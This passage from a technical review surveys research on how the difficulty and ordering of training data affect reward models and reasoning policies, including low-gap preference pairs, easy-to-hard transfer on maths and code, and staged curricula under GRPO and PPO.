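| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

Across all categories combined, the low-gap tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets and came close to the full data on three. On maths and code, it scored below a random tenth on three datasets and below the full data on all four. The reward model trained on Skywork's low-gap pairs scored 77.9 on hard chat comparisons, against 68.9 for the full data, but lost 22 points on reasoning. Training on a random tenth caused most of the same loss, so the main problem is probably too few maths and code pairs of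 any kind.

Qi and colleagues also tested the easiest tenth by Gao and colleagues' method. Its overall score also beat that of a random tenth on all four datasets but trailed the low-gap tenth by 0.1 to 2.8 points. In DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model, low-gap pairs led easy pairs by 1.3 to 3.1 points in length-controlled win rate. This isn't quite a fair test of Selective DPO, which keeps at least half of the data. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too little leaves the model with only the simplest examples.

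### Between the extremes

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, built pairs with controlled gaps instead of selecting existing ones. They had a model write 200 answers to each prompt, scored them all with a reward model, and took the answers at seven points in the distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean $\mu$, and one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side. That makes 21 possible kinds of pair. They trained a DPO policy on each kind for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are some of the length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

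| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | Largest | 43.1% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $4\sigma$ | 48.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $2\sigma$ | 47.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ | 43.7% |
| $\mu$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ | 38.8% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | 34.6% |

The widest gap gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao, Ye and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. The narrowest gap in the table gave the worst result. They recommend pairing a preferred answer near the top with a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean.

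The three pairs with a gap of $2\sigma$ qualify that recommendation. Their gaps are equal, but their win rates range from 38.8% to 47.8%, rising with the quality of the preferred answer. For DPO, the quality of the preferred answer therefore matters as well as the gap, because the policy learns to write more like that answer. This reason for using excellent preferred answers doesn't apply to reward models, so the pairs that worked best here may not be the best ones for training them.

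Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that external and implicit gaps often conflict on the same pair. They measure how far the model's current implicit gap is from a target set by the external gap. A pair scores highly if an outside judge finds it clear and the model has not yet learned it. Training on pairs chosen this way beat selection by existing measures across several base models and training objectives. Both camps could be partly right, since the measure favours pairs with a large gap for the judge and a small one for the model.

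### What could reconcile the results

Model size explains the pattern within several of these studies, but not the disagreement between them. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs had the largest advantage in small models. In Deng and colleagues' study, training on the best tenth of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 39.7% to 46.2% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for one with 14 billion. Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that a stronger model of the same size learned about as much from hard prompts as from easier ones. However, Qi and colleagues' reward models gained from low-gap pairs even though, at 2 billion parameters, they were among the smallest models in these studies.

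Label noise is a more plausible explanation for part of the effect, since hard pairs did less damage on Gao and colleagues' cleaner dataset than on UltraFeedback. But Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs kept their advantage even when an oracle measured the gaps, so noise doesn't explain all of it.

The choice of model that measures the gap seems to matter more than whether hard pairs come last or are left out. Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both trained DPO models on the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. Deng and colleagues' model had a win rate of 37.0%, against 82.9% with random pairs. Qi and colleagues' model did slightly better than with random pairs, at 18.4% against 17.5% on a harder test. Deng and colleagues' scoring model had learned from 2,000 pairs of the same dataset, so a strongly negative gap meant that a pair contradicted the dataset's usual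 preferences. Qi and colleagues' scoring model had gone through preference training elsewhere, and its low gaps may have marked pairs it had not learned to judge. This explanation is a guess, because the number of pairs and the size of the learner also differed. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* supports the general point, as it measures how individual pairs influence validation results and finds that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

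Some of the disagreement is about which kind of difficulty to measure. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* compared easy, medium, hard and random examples for GRPO under a fixed annotation budget. The hardest gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and the easiest gave the smallest. This looks like the reverse of Wibisono and colleagues' result for GRPO, but they measure difficulty by the gap between two answers, while *Hard Examples Are All You Need* estimates task difficulty from a base model's repeated attempts at each example. Both results could be right if the most useful data consists of hard tasks with clear comparisons.

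Hard pairs may also harm reward models less than policies. OpenAI's summarisation reward models were less accurate when trained without the least confident labels, and those in Curriculum-RLAIF did worse when trained on contrastive pairs alone than on all four stages. The exception is the fifth of pairs with the lowest gaps, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues found useful only after flipping the labels.

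Most of the evidence for pruning comes from tests of general conversation, such as AlpacaEval 2, where distinguishing good style from bad helps a lot. Results on maths are less favourable to pruning at either end of the difficulty range. Removing the hard half of UltraFeedback lowered the GSM8K scores of all four of Gao and colleagues' policies, and keeping only the lowest-gap tenth lowered the reasoning scores of Qi and colleagues' reward models on all four datasets. Neither team compared training a reward model on the hardest maths and code pairs last with leaving those pairs out.

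## Models trained on easy maths, reasoning and code, then tested on hard problems

Several teams have trained models on easy tasks and tested them on hard ones, which amounts to using only the first stage of a curriculum. None of these teams then trained on harder examples, so their results don't test staging, but they provide a baseline that any later stage would have to beat. Lin and colleagues' later stages did beat training on contrastive pairs alone, but those stages differed in comparison difficulty, whereas the easy-to-hard studies mostly vary task difficulty.

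### Reward models trained on MATH levels 1 to 3

Sun and colleagues reasoned that because checking a solution is easier than writing one, a checker might transfer to hard problems better than a solver. They used solutions and answers for MATH levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Their base models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. The step labels came from human annotations in the PRM800K dataset and automatic estimates in Math-Shepherd. The test set, MATH500, has 500 problems from all five levels.

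They first used the reward models to choose among many solutions to the same problem. In majority voting, the usual method, the most common final answer wins. In weighted voting, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score, so the total for an answer $a$ is

$$W(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\;\prod_{j} p_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the reward model's probability that its step $j$ is correct. Because the probabilities multiply, one doubtful step can cancel a solution's vote.

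In one level 5 problem, a robot travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The correct answer is 10 metres. Of the sampled solutions, 139 mixed up hours and seconds and gave 36 metres, while 99 gave the right answer, so majority voting fails. The hybrid reward model, which learned from both step labels and final answers, gave the wrong solutions a total score of 11.3 and the right ones 23.7, so weighted voting succeeds.

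Reranking 1,024 solutions per problem with an easy-trained reward model brought the 34-billion-parameter model to 52.5% on MATH500. The best majority-voting score for an easy-trained model of that size was 46.0%, with 256 solutions, so some of the difference may come from the extra samples. Weighted voting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that evaluators transfer better than generators. But majority voting leaves more hard problems unsolved, so any useful selection method has more room to improve results there. There is no comparison with a reward model trained on all five levels, so the reranking results show that easy labels are useful on hard problems but not how much accuracy is lost by leaving out hard labels.

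The reward models' own accuracy was moderate. Sun and colleagues measured it on balanced sets, where guessing yields 50%.

| Reward model (7B) | Judging single steps | Judging whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Hybrid | 79.8% | 74.4% |

These figures are broken down by subject but not by level. The hybrid model transferred best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

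### Training a solver against an easy-trained reward model

Sun and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter solver with PPO, using the process reward models to provide the rewards. On hard problems, the only reward came from a model that had never been trained on solutions to hard problems. The table gives the solver's accuracy on MATH500 for both sources of labels.

| Training of the solver | PRM800K: levels 1–3 | PRM800K: levels 4–5 | Math-Shepherd: levels 1–3 | Math-Shepherd: levels 4–5 |
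|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, rewarded for the right answer | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, rewarded for the right answer | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| PPO on all problems, with the easy-trained reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last row is the best in every column, even compared with the third row, where the solver had the true answers to the hard problems. Its overall score with Math-Shepherd labels was 34.0%, against 33.0% for the best earlier reinforcement-learning result, which used labels from all levels. The difference is five problems out of 500.

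Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Judging from the scores, MATH500 has 238 problems at levels 1 to 3 and 262 at levels 4 and 5. With PRM800K, the solver in the last row got 48 more problems right than the supervised one, 41 of them easy. With Math-Shepherd it got 26 more right, 23 of them easy, and a gain of three hard problems out of 262 is well within sampling error. Iterative DPO also reached 34.0% using easy problems alone, and adding the hard questions lowered its score to 29.2%.

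The design also includes a little hard supervision, because Sun and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each reinforcement-learning run by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels. This doesn't explain the differences between those runs, since they all used it, but a developer without answers to hard problems couldn't do the same.

### Reward models for code, trained on introductory problems

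For code, Sun and colleagues trained outcome reward models on the introductory tier of APPS and tested them on 500 problems: 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition. Code Llama wrote up to 16 programs for each problem, and the reward model picked one. For the 34-billion-parameter models, the table shows the share of problems where the chosen program passed every test.

| Program | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
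|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample, generator trained on introductory problems | 21.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Most probable program, generator trained on all tiers | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Reward model's choice of 16 | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| At least one of 16 correct | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% |

On interview problems, the easy-trained reward model doubled the score of a generator trained on all tiers. The last row shows the highest score any selector could achieve. The reward model reached about 68% of this ceiling on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. These ratios are approximate, and the competition figure is based on three successes out of a possible eight. Hard problems also usually have fewer correct programs among the 16, which makes it harder to pick a correct one even if the reward model judges programs equally well.

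### Preference reward models in GENIES

Sun and colleagues' reward models learned from single solutions, whereas Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained ordinary preference reward models. They used LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters and at most 650 training pairs. They built 69 tests in which the training pairs deliberately differed from the test pairs. Six of these went from easy to hard, covering everyday instructions, ARC science questions, maths, code, logic puzzles about rankings, and Raven matrices (pattern-completion puzzles). They defined difficulty by how many English-speaking people could evaluate the task, which is a human signal. In most of their datasets one answer clearly fails the instruction, so the comparisons are fairly clear-cut even where the tasks are hard.

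Accuracy on the hard pairs can mislead, because a pretrained model may already prefer the right answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured the improvement over a baseline:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is the reward model's accuracy on the target pairs, $Z$ the accuracy of a rule that picks whichever answer the pretrained model finds less surprising, and $T$ the accuracy that a model can reach by training on the target data. A negative value means that training on easy pairs did worse than this simple rule.

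On Raven matrices, the reward model trained on easy puzzles reached about 75% on much harder ones. Code was the clear failure, with a score of −0.06. Random guessing scored −0.28 on the same test. If $T$ is near 1, as it was for most of the 69 tests, the baseline was right about 78% of the time and the trained reward model about 72%. Training on easy code had made the model slightly worse at judging hard code, though it still did better than chance. On everyday instructions, the score was 0.18, which corresponds to a rise from roughly 65% to 83%.

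Two of the six easy-to-hard tests, those for code and everyday instructions, are among the 15 most challenging tests that Clymer and colleagues chose for their benchmark. By that count, transfer was weak in a third of the easy-to-hard cases, though the instruction test still shows a solid gain. The best training method they tried scored near or below random guessing on 6 of the 15, but those six tested other changes, such as moving from ordinary instructions to questions that invite popular misconceptions.

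Two of the other tests are relevant to a curriculum that starts with easy pairs. In one, the training pairs contrasted bad answers with worse ones and the test pairs contrasted better answers. The reward model scored 0.09 with standard fine-tuning, well below the 0.38 for random guessing. In the other, the preferred answer was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. The reward model got almost every test pair wrong, and it kept favouring short answers even when a tenth of its training pairs preferred the longer one. In some other tests, as few as six target examples among 650 changed the outcome completely. A small number of hard pairs might therefore correct a great deal, but Clymer and colleagues mixed the target examples in throughout training and did not test adding them at the end.

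### Supervision gap recovered

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) concerns models that answer questions, with no reward model involved. Its main measure compares three accuracies on the same hard questions:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Here SGR stands for supervision gap recovered, "Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after training on easy or hard data, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy without training examples. Suppose a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 54% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data. The easy data recovers 14 of the 20 points that hard data adds, so the SGR is 70%.

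The team split the data by the six human measures described earlier, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. They also used one model measure, the average confidence of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the right answer after learning from 5 to 900 examples. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and in the main experiments "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

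| Dataset | Difficulty measure | SGR | 95% confidence interval | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 | 1,588 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking required | 100% | ±20 | 1,588 |
| MMLU (science exams) | High school or college | 97% | ±59 | 603 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 | 427 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 | 333 |

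Only the estimate in the first row is precise. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%, so the data is consistent with easy examples being useless or better than hard ones. The intervals are wide partly because the SGR divides by a small accuracy gap. On the MMLU questions, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%. With a gap of about eight points, an error of two points in one accuracy can move the SGR by about 25 points.

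A more basic objection is that ten examples can't teach much science. The team agrees, and suggests that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. To check whether the examples merely taught the answer format, they used trivially simple questions in the same format, and found that the difficulty of the examples still affected the results. But the finding depends on the model already having the knowledge, and test questions may have been in the pretraining data. A reward model for hard proofs may need to judge things its base model has never learned.

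The SGR also fell as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widened. On college science questions, it was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. Every test question had a reliable label, so the results may not extend to problems that people can't solve.

The team also trained classifiers on 10 to 320 examples, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same budget, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

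### Newer tests on answering models

Later work on models that answer questions supports transfer to slightly harder problems but not to much harder ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, based on the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models for each benchmark. They split each ranking into ten equal groups, then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

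Gains were largest on the difficulty groups next to the one used for training and shrank with distance, sometimes leaving scores lower than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions improved on nearby groups, but the gain disappeared by about the middle of the difficulty range. Training on the hardest group didn't reliably help on easy questions either.

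Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to both 2024 studies, but they tested no reward models, so Sun and colleagues' claim about evaluators is unaffected. Kordi and colleagues' training sets were also small, with about 130 problems per group for MATH, and their starting models had already been through instruction training, which leaves less for easy examples to bring out. They compared each result with the starting model, whereas the SGR compares easy training with hard training. Sun and colleagues made the easy-versus-hard comparison with supervised solvers. On levels 4 and 5, solvers trained on hard solutions scored 13.0% and 15.3% with the two datasets, and those trained on easy ones scored 12.2% and 14.9%. Easy data was nearly as good as hard data, though scores were low with both.

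Reinforcement learning shows a similar limit. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on maths problems at complexity levels 1 and 2 consistently improved results at level 3, but the gains flattened as complexity rose. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, each on a different difficulty level. The models trained on easier levels failed to generalise to harder problems, while those trained on levels 4 and 5 did best overall and could still solve simple problems. The team chose each model's best checkpoint using the same balanced test set it used to compare the models, which inflates all five scores.

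Two studies are more favourable to easy data. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 low-complexity planning tasks. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder tasks, with GRPO improving it most. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on 2,000 problems from one MATH level at a time, with a fixed process reward model. Accuracy on MATH500 was 73.7% after training on level 5, 73.0% after level 4 and 72.4% after level 3. This 1.3-point spread is smaller than the sampling error for 500 problems.

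That last experiment also shows how quickly hard tests become outdated. Two years earlier, Sun and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter solver scored 34.0% on the same test. Levels 4 and 5 of MATH are no longer demanding, and none of these newer studies repeated Sun and colleagues' reward-model experiment on a harder test.

*POPE* (2026) comes closest to testing whether easy problems help a model learn hard ones. It mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easy ones that the base model solved on about 30% of attempts. At first, reinforcement learning on the mixture raised the chance of solving a hard problem within 32 attempts faster than training on the hard problems alone, but that chance then levelled off at a lower value. The easy and hard problems were again mixed throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen if training began with easy problems and then dropped them.

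### Judging code by rules that a program can check

Among the newer studies, *MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a reward model for code quality, because its models judge programs. A linter is a program that scans code for breaches of fixed rules. It can detect a password written into the code, but not breaches that depend on what the code is for. For instance, one of Python's official guidelines recommends a special random number generator for security-sensitive choices. The ordinary generator is fine for a card game but dangerous for a password reset, and a linter can't tell which of these the code is for.

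Naik and colleagues used a linter to label about 53,000 training examples. Each prompt contained a written rule and a file of code, and the model had to list the lines that broke the rule. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the linter's answers. They then sampled five answers to each prompt, scored each by how well its lines matched the linter's, and ran DPO on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2. The hard test has 536 hand-labelled examples covering 15 guidelines.

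The table shows the F-score for detecting violations as the test rules move further from the training rules. The F-score balances missed violations against false alarms.

| Model | Rules seen in training | Similar rules | Different rules | Hard guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 25.9 |
| After supervised training | 82.8 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| After supervised training and DPO | 83.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 70.4 |

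Supervised training taught the model the rules it had seen, but almost none of that learning carried over to new rules. DPO added little on the seen rules but improved results on new ones, including those that no linter can check. Plain supervised fine-tuning was also the exception in the planning study, and it is the only method that Kordi and colleagues tried, so the method may partly explain their pessimism. Reward models learn from comparisons, as DPO does, so the rows with better results are more relevant to them. But no one in this work trained a separate reward model, and the two training steps used the same easy rules, so the sequence is not a difficulty curriculum.

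Part of the gain on hard guidelines comes from the model reporting problems more readily. Supervised training had cut the share of violations found from 17% to 8%, and DPO raised it to 70%. Precision, the share of reported problems that are real, also rose from 53% before training to 70%, so the model became better at identifying real problems. It was still poor at locating the right lines, with an F-score of 25.0.

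The written rule was essential. When Naik and colleagues trained on the same examples but replaced each rule with a general request to find quality problems, the score on the hard guidelines was zero. This overstates the loss, because the scoring required the model to identify the particular kind of violation, which is nearly impossible without being told what to look for. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent of the written rule would be a rubric in the prompt.

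A policy trained with such a model as its reward would often lose reward for clean code, because the model flagged 24.5% of the files that broke no rule. A version that reasoned before answering flagged only 5.1% of these files, but it found just half of the violations.

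## Staged curricula for models that solve maths, logic and coding problems

Training on easy problems alone only partly prepares a model for the hardest ones, so the obvious next step is to add harder problems in stages. Most experiments with staged training on maths, reasoning and code train the model that solves the problems, because a program can check its answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. A correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so no reward model is involved.

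### GRPO and problems the model never solves

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each answer an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right.

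| Chance of solving the problem on one attempt | Chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

On a problem in the last row, the model writes about 1,000 answers for every group it learns anything from. This is the sparse-reward argument for staging, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) builds on it by gradually shifting sampling from easy tasks to hard ones. It includes a proof that a well-designed curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the hard task. A random mixture of easy and hard problems is a harder baseline to beat, though, because it also contains problems the model can solve.

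Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named endpoint. On networks with ten branches of ten nodes, the model's success rate started at zero and stayed there under four reinforcement-learning methods, including two that reward useful intermediate steps. When half of the training puzzles had only five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with the ordinary algorithm and no easy-to-hard schedule.

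The choice of easy puzzles mattered. Adding puzzles with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and stop, and it still failed the large puzzles. Mixing all the available sizes worked without anyone having to choose among them. A model trained on an equal mixture solved about 85% of the large puzzles, compared with about 65% for one trained only on five-by-five puzzles. In a random mixture, the hard puzzles have no effect until the model first solves one, so it learns from the easier ones first. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test whether a deliberate order would do better.

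### Keeping the success rate near one half

AdaRFT, the method for which Shi and colleagues rated problems by 128 attempts each, adjusts difficulty to the learner during training. It keeps a target difficulty $T$ between 0 and 100 and fills each batch with the problems whose ratings are closest to it. After each batch, it updates the target:

$$T' = T + 50\,\tanh\big(2\,(R - 0.5)\big),$$

where $R$ is the share of the model's answers that were correct. The new target always stays within the range of the ratings. If the model gets 70% right, the target rises by 19 points. If it gets 30% right, the target falls by 19.

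The 50% target is based on the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. This variance is largest when $p$ is one half. Shi and colleagues use a result in which the variance sets a lower bound on the distance between the ideal policy and the current one. A larger lower bound doesn't guarantee a larger distance, but in their experiments a 50% target gave better accuracy than 20% or 80%.

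The experiments used two Qwen models, trained with PPO for about 100 steps on three sets of 10,000 competition problems with different shares of hard ones. One comparison run left out problems that the model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. Another raised the difficulty at a fixed rate, regardless of how well the model was doing. The table shows average accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

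| Model and training set | Ordinary PPO | Filtered problems | Fixed easy-to-hard | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| 1.5B, balanced | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| 1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| 7B, mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| 7B, balanced | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.9% |

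AdaRFT beat ordinary PPO by 2.2 points on average and scored higher in every row. The fixed easy-to-hard schedule averaged 0.2 points below ordinary PPO, so easy-to-hard ordering alone does not explain AdaRFT's gain. Under the fixed schedule, the success rate began well above one half and later fell below it because difficulty rose faster than the model improved. AdaRFT also changes which problems the model trains on and how often, since it draws only from those near the target difficulty.

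The table gives one figure per setting, and two of the six equally weighted benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so a one-point difference means little. The difference was larger when the 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on problems rated 97 or above. It received almost no reward for most of the run and improved little.

### Random order under a fixed budget

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of problem order alone in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They generated three sets of problems whose difficulty they knew exactly. In the first, each character's holdings depend on the previous character's, and difficulty is the number of steps in the chain. In the second, the task is to add up what everyone owns. The third consists of logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

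They compared random order with four schedules. The first two moved through the levels one at a time, either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The third started with the easiest level and kept adding harder ones, and the fourth started with the hardest level and kept adding easier ones. Every run had the same number of updates. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, by supervised learning and GRPO, and also tried PPO. The test problems included levels harder than any in training.

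No schedule reliably beat random order. The table shows GRPO accuracy on the hardest test levels, with the one-level-at-a-time curriculum in the last column.

| Model and problem type | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, chains | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chains | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, chains | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sums | 0% | 53% | 52% |
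| Llama 3.2 3B, sums | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, sums | 51% | 59% | 58% |

The sums are a fair test of the sparse-reward argument, because before training the smallest Llama model solved only 4–10% of the problems at the four hardest training levels. Random mixing still raised its accuracy to at least 94% on all four, as did the curriculum. The reward also included a little credit for a readable answer, so the model could still learn the format from a group without a correct answer.

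These tests can't detect small effects, because with 128 test problems per level the standard error is up to 4.4 points. Mordig and colleagues also did not examine how fast the models learned or try schedules that respond to the learner, so their result doesn't contradict AdaRFT's.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that staging hurt performance. They pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on short, simple puzzles about people and the objects they exchange, then trained it with GRPO on 220,000 tasks. A uniform mixture beat a curriculum with three blocks, which beat one with six. This held for both main types of reasoning, whether they defined difficulty by the length of the reasoning or by the amount of distracting detail.

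Zhu and colleagues suggest that at each switch, the model forgets some of the previous block and uses part of its budget adapting to the next. They add that several studies favouring curricula did not hold the total budget fixed. Their own evidence comes from one run per schedule on a very small model, and they caution against reading much into gaps of a few points.

On Mordig and colleagues' chains, models that had moved on from the easiest level scored the same on it as models that kept seeing it, so there was no sign of forgetting. A long chain contains shorter ones, so training on hard chains also gives practice on easy ones.

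### When harder problems stop paying

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) studied how far a curriculum should go by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K. Their staged curriculum had five overlapping bands of difficulty. The first band contained problems that the current model solved in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts, and the last contained problems it solved in 1 to 3. The model moved to the next band when its accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving. A fixed-medium run used only the middle band, where the model succeeded 3 to 5 times. For a static run, they sorted the whole training set once by the starting model's success rate.

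| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% | 0.3 |
| Fixed-medium band | 64.5% | 0.2 |
| Static easy-to-hard order | 65.2% | 0.2 |
| Staged, end of the fourth band | 65.9% | 0.8 |
| Staged, 100 updates into the fifth band | 64.1% | 0.5 |

The static run comes closest to isolating the effect of problem order, because it uses the same problems as ordinary GRPO. It beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.8 points with each of the three random seeds, or about ten questions out of 1,319. The staged run gained 1.5 points, but it trained on fewer problems and selected them differently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the staged run, because its checkpoint was chosen using a separate set of problems, while the scores for the other three methods are their best test scores at any point in training.

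Li and colleagues attribute the decline after the best checkpoint to the fifth band being too hard, but prolonged training on a narrow band may have contributed as much. In two of the three runs, accuracy on the separate problems had already dropped by 9 and 12 points while the model was still training on the fourth band.

They also tracked 1,495 problems through an ordinary run. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%, and only 21% of the problems that began in the medium band were still in it at the end. Some of this movement is measurement error. A problem with a constant 70% chance of success, measured from 32 answers at each of 14 checkpoints, would show a gap of about 28 points between its highest and lowest scores by chance alone, and the average gap they observed was 27.7 points. The ranking of problems remained fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish,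 which may be why the static order worked.

### Generating problems at the learner's level

One of the clearest gains of 2026 came from making new problems instead of sorting old ones. In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for AIME, a hard American school competition. In each of 20 rounds, the model attempted every current problem 16 times. GPT-5-mini then wrote variants of the problems the model had solved 8 to 15 times, for instance by asking for a different quantity in the same triangle. The model then trained with GRPO on the 300 variants it solved closest to half the time.

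The model solved 5.6% of the test problems before training. Training on 6,000 generated problems raised this to 14.5% without the curriculum and 16.5% with it. The test has 60 problems from two years of the competition, so the difference is about one extra problem per attempt at the whole test. Starting from problems the model mostly solved also worked better than starting from those it solved 1 to 7 times out of 16.

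The two runs used different problems, so the difference in their results measures the value of matching problems to the model, not of ordering them. Bao and colleagues also designed the variants not to raise difficulty systematically, and their curriculum gets harder only as the model improves.

*Ladders of Thought* (2026) ranks four schedules from best to worst as adaptive, easy-to-hard, random and hard-to-easy. Models trained in random order learned quickly at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy.

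### Code

There is little controlled evidence on code. In the earlier fine-tuning comparison of three schedules, random order did slightly better on code than the easy-to-hard curriculum. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to fix security flaws in three stages, ordered by how many separate places in the code the human fix changed. The first stage includes fixes in two places, because training only on fixes in one place made the model's repairs too local. In the two-branch puzzles, the easy examples similarly taught a habit that failed on the hard ones.

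*Selective Left-Shift* (2026) chooses problems for less common programming languages by a difficulty rating based on attempts by both people and models, but it doesn't order them. It also gives a program that doesn't compile a small reward that grows as the number of compiler errors falls. Wrong programs can therefore earn different rewards, so the model can learn from a group of attempts even when none is correct. For code, a more informative reward may solve the same problem as staging.

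### What separates the gains from the null results

The table groups the comparisons by whether the schedule adapts to the learner. Each gain is measured against ordinary training or training without the curriculum, and the benchmarks differ, so only the broad pattern is meaningful.

| Study | Schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed blocks | Negative |
| Shi and colleagues | Fixed rise in difficulty | −0.2 points |
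| Mordig and colleagues | Fixed levels | None consistent |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed order from the starting model | +0.8 points |
| Li and colleagues | Bands based on the current model | +1.5 points |
| Bao and colleagues | New problems near the current model's level | +2.0 points |
| Shi and colleagues | Target follows the current success rate | +2.2 points |

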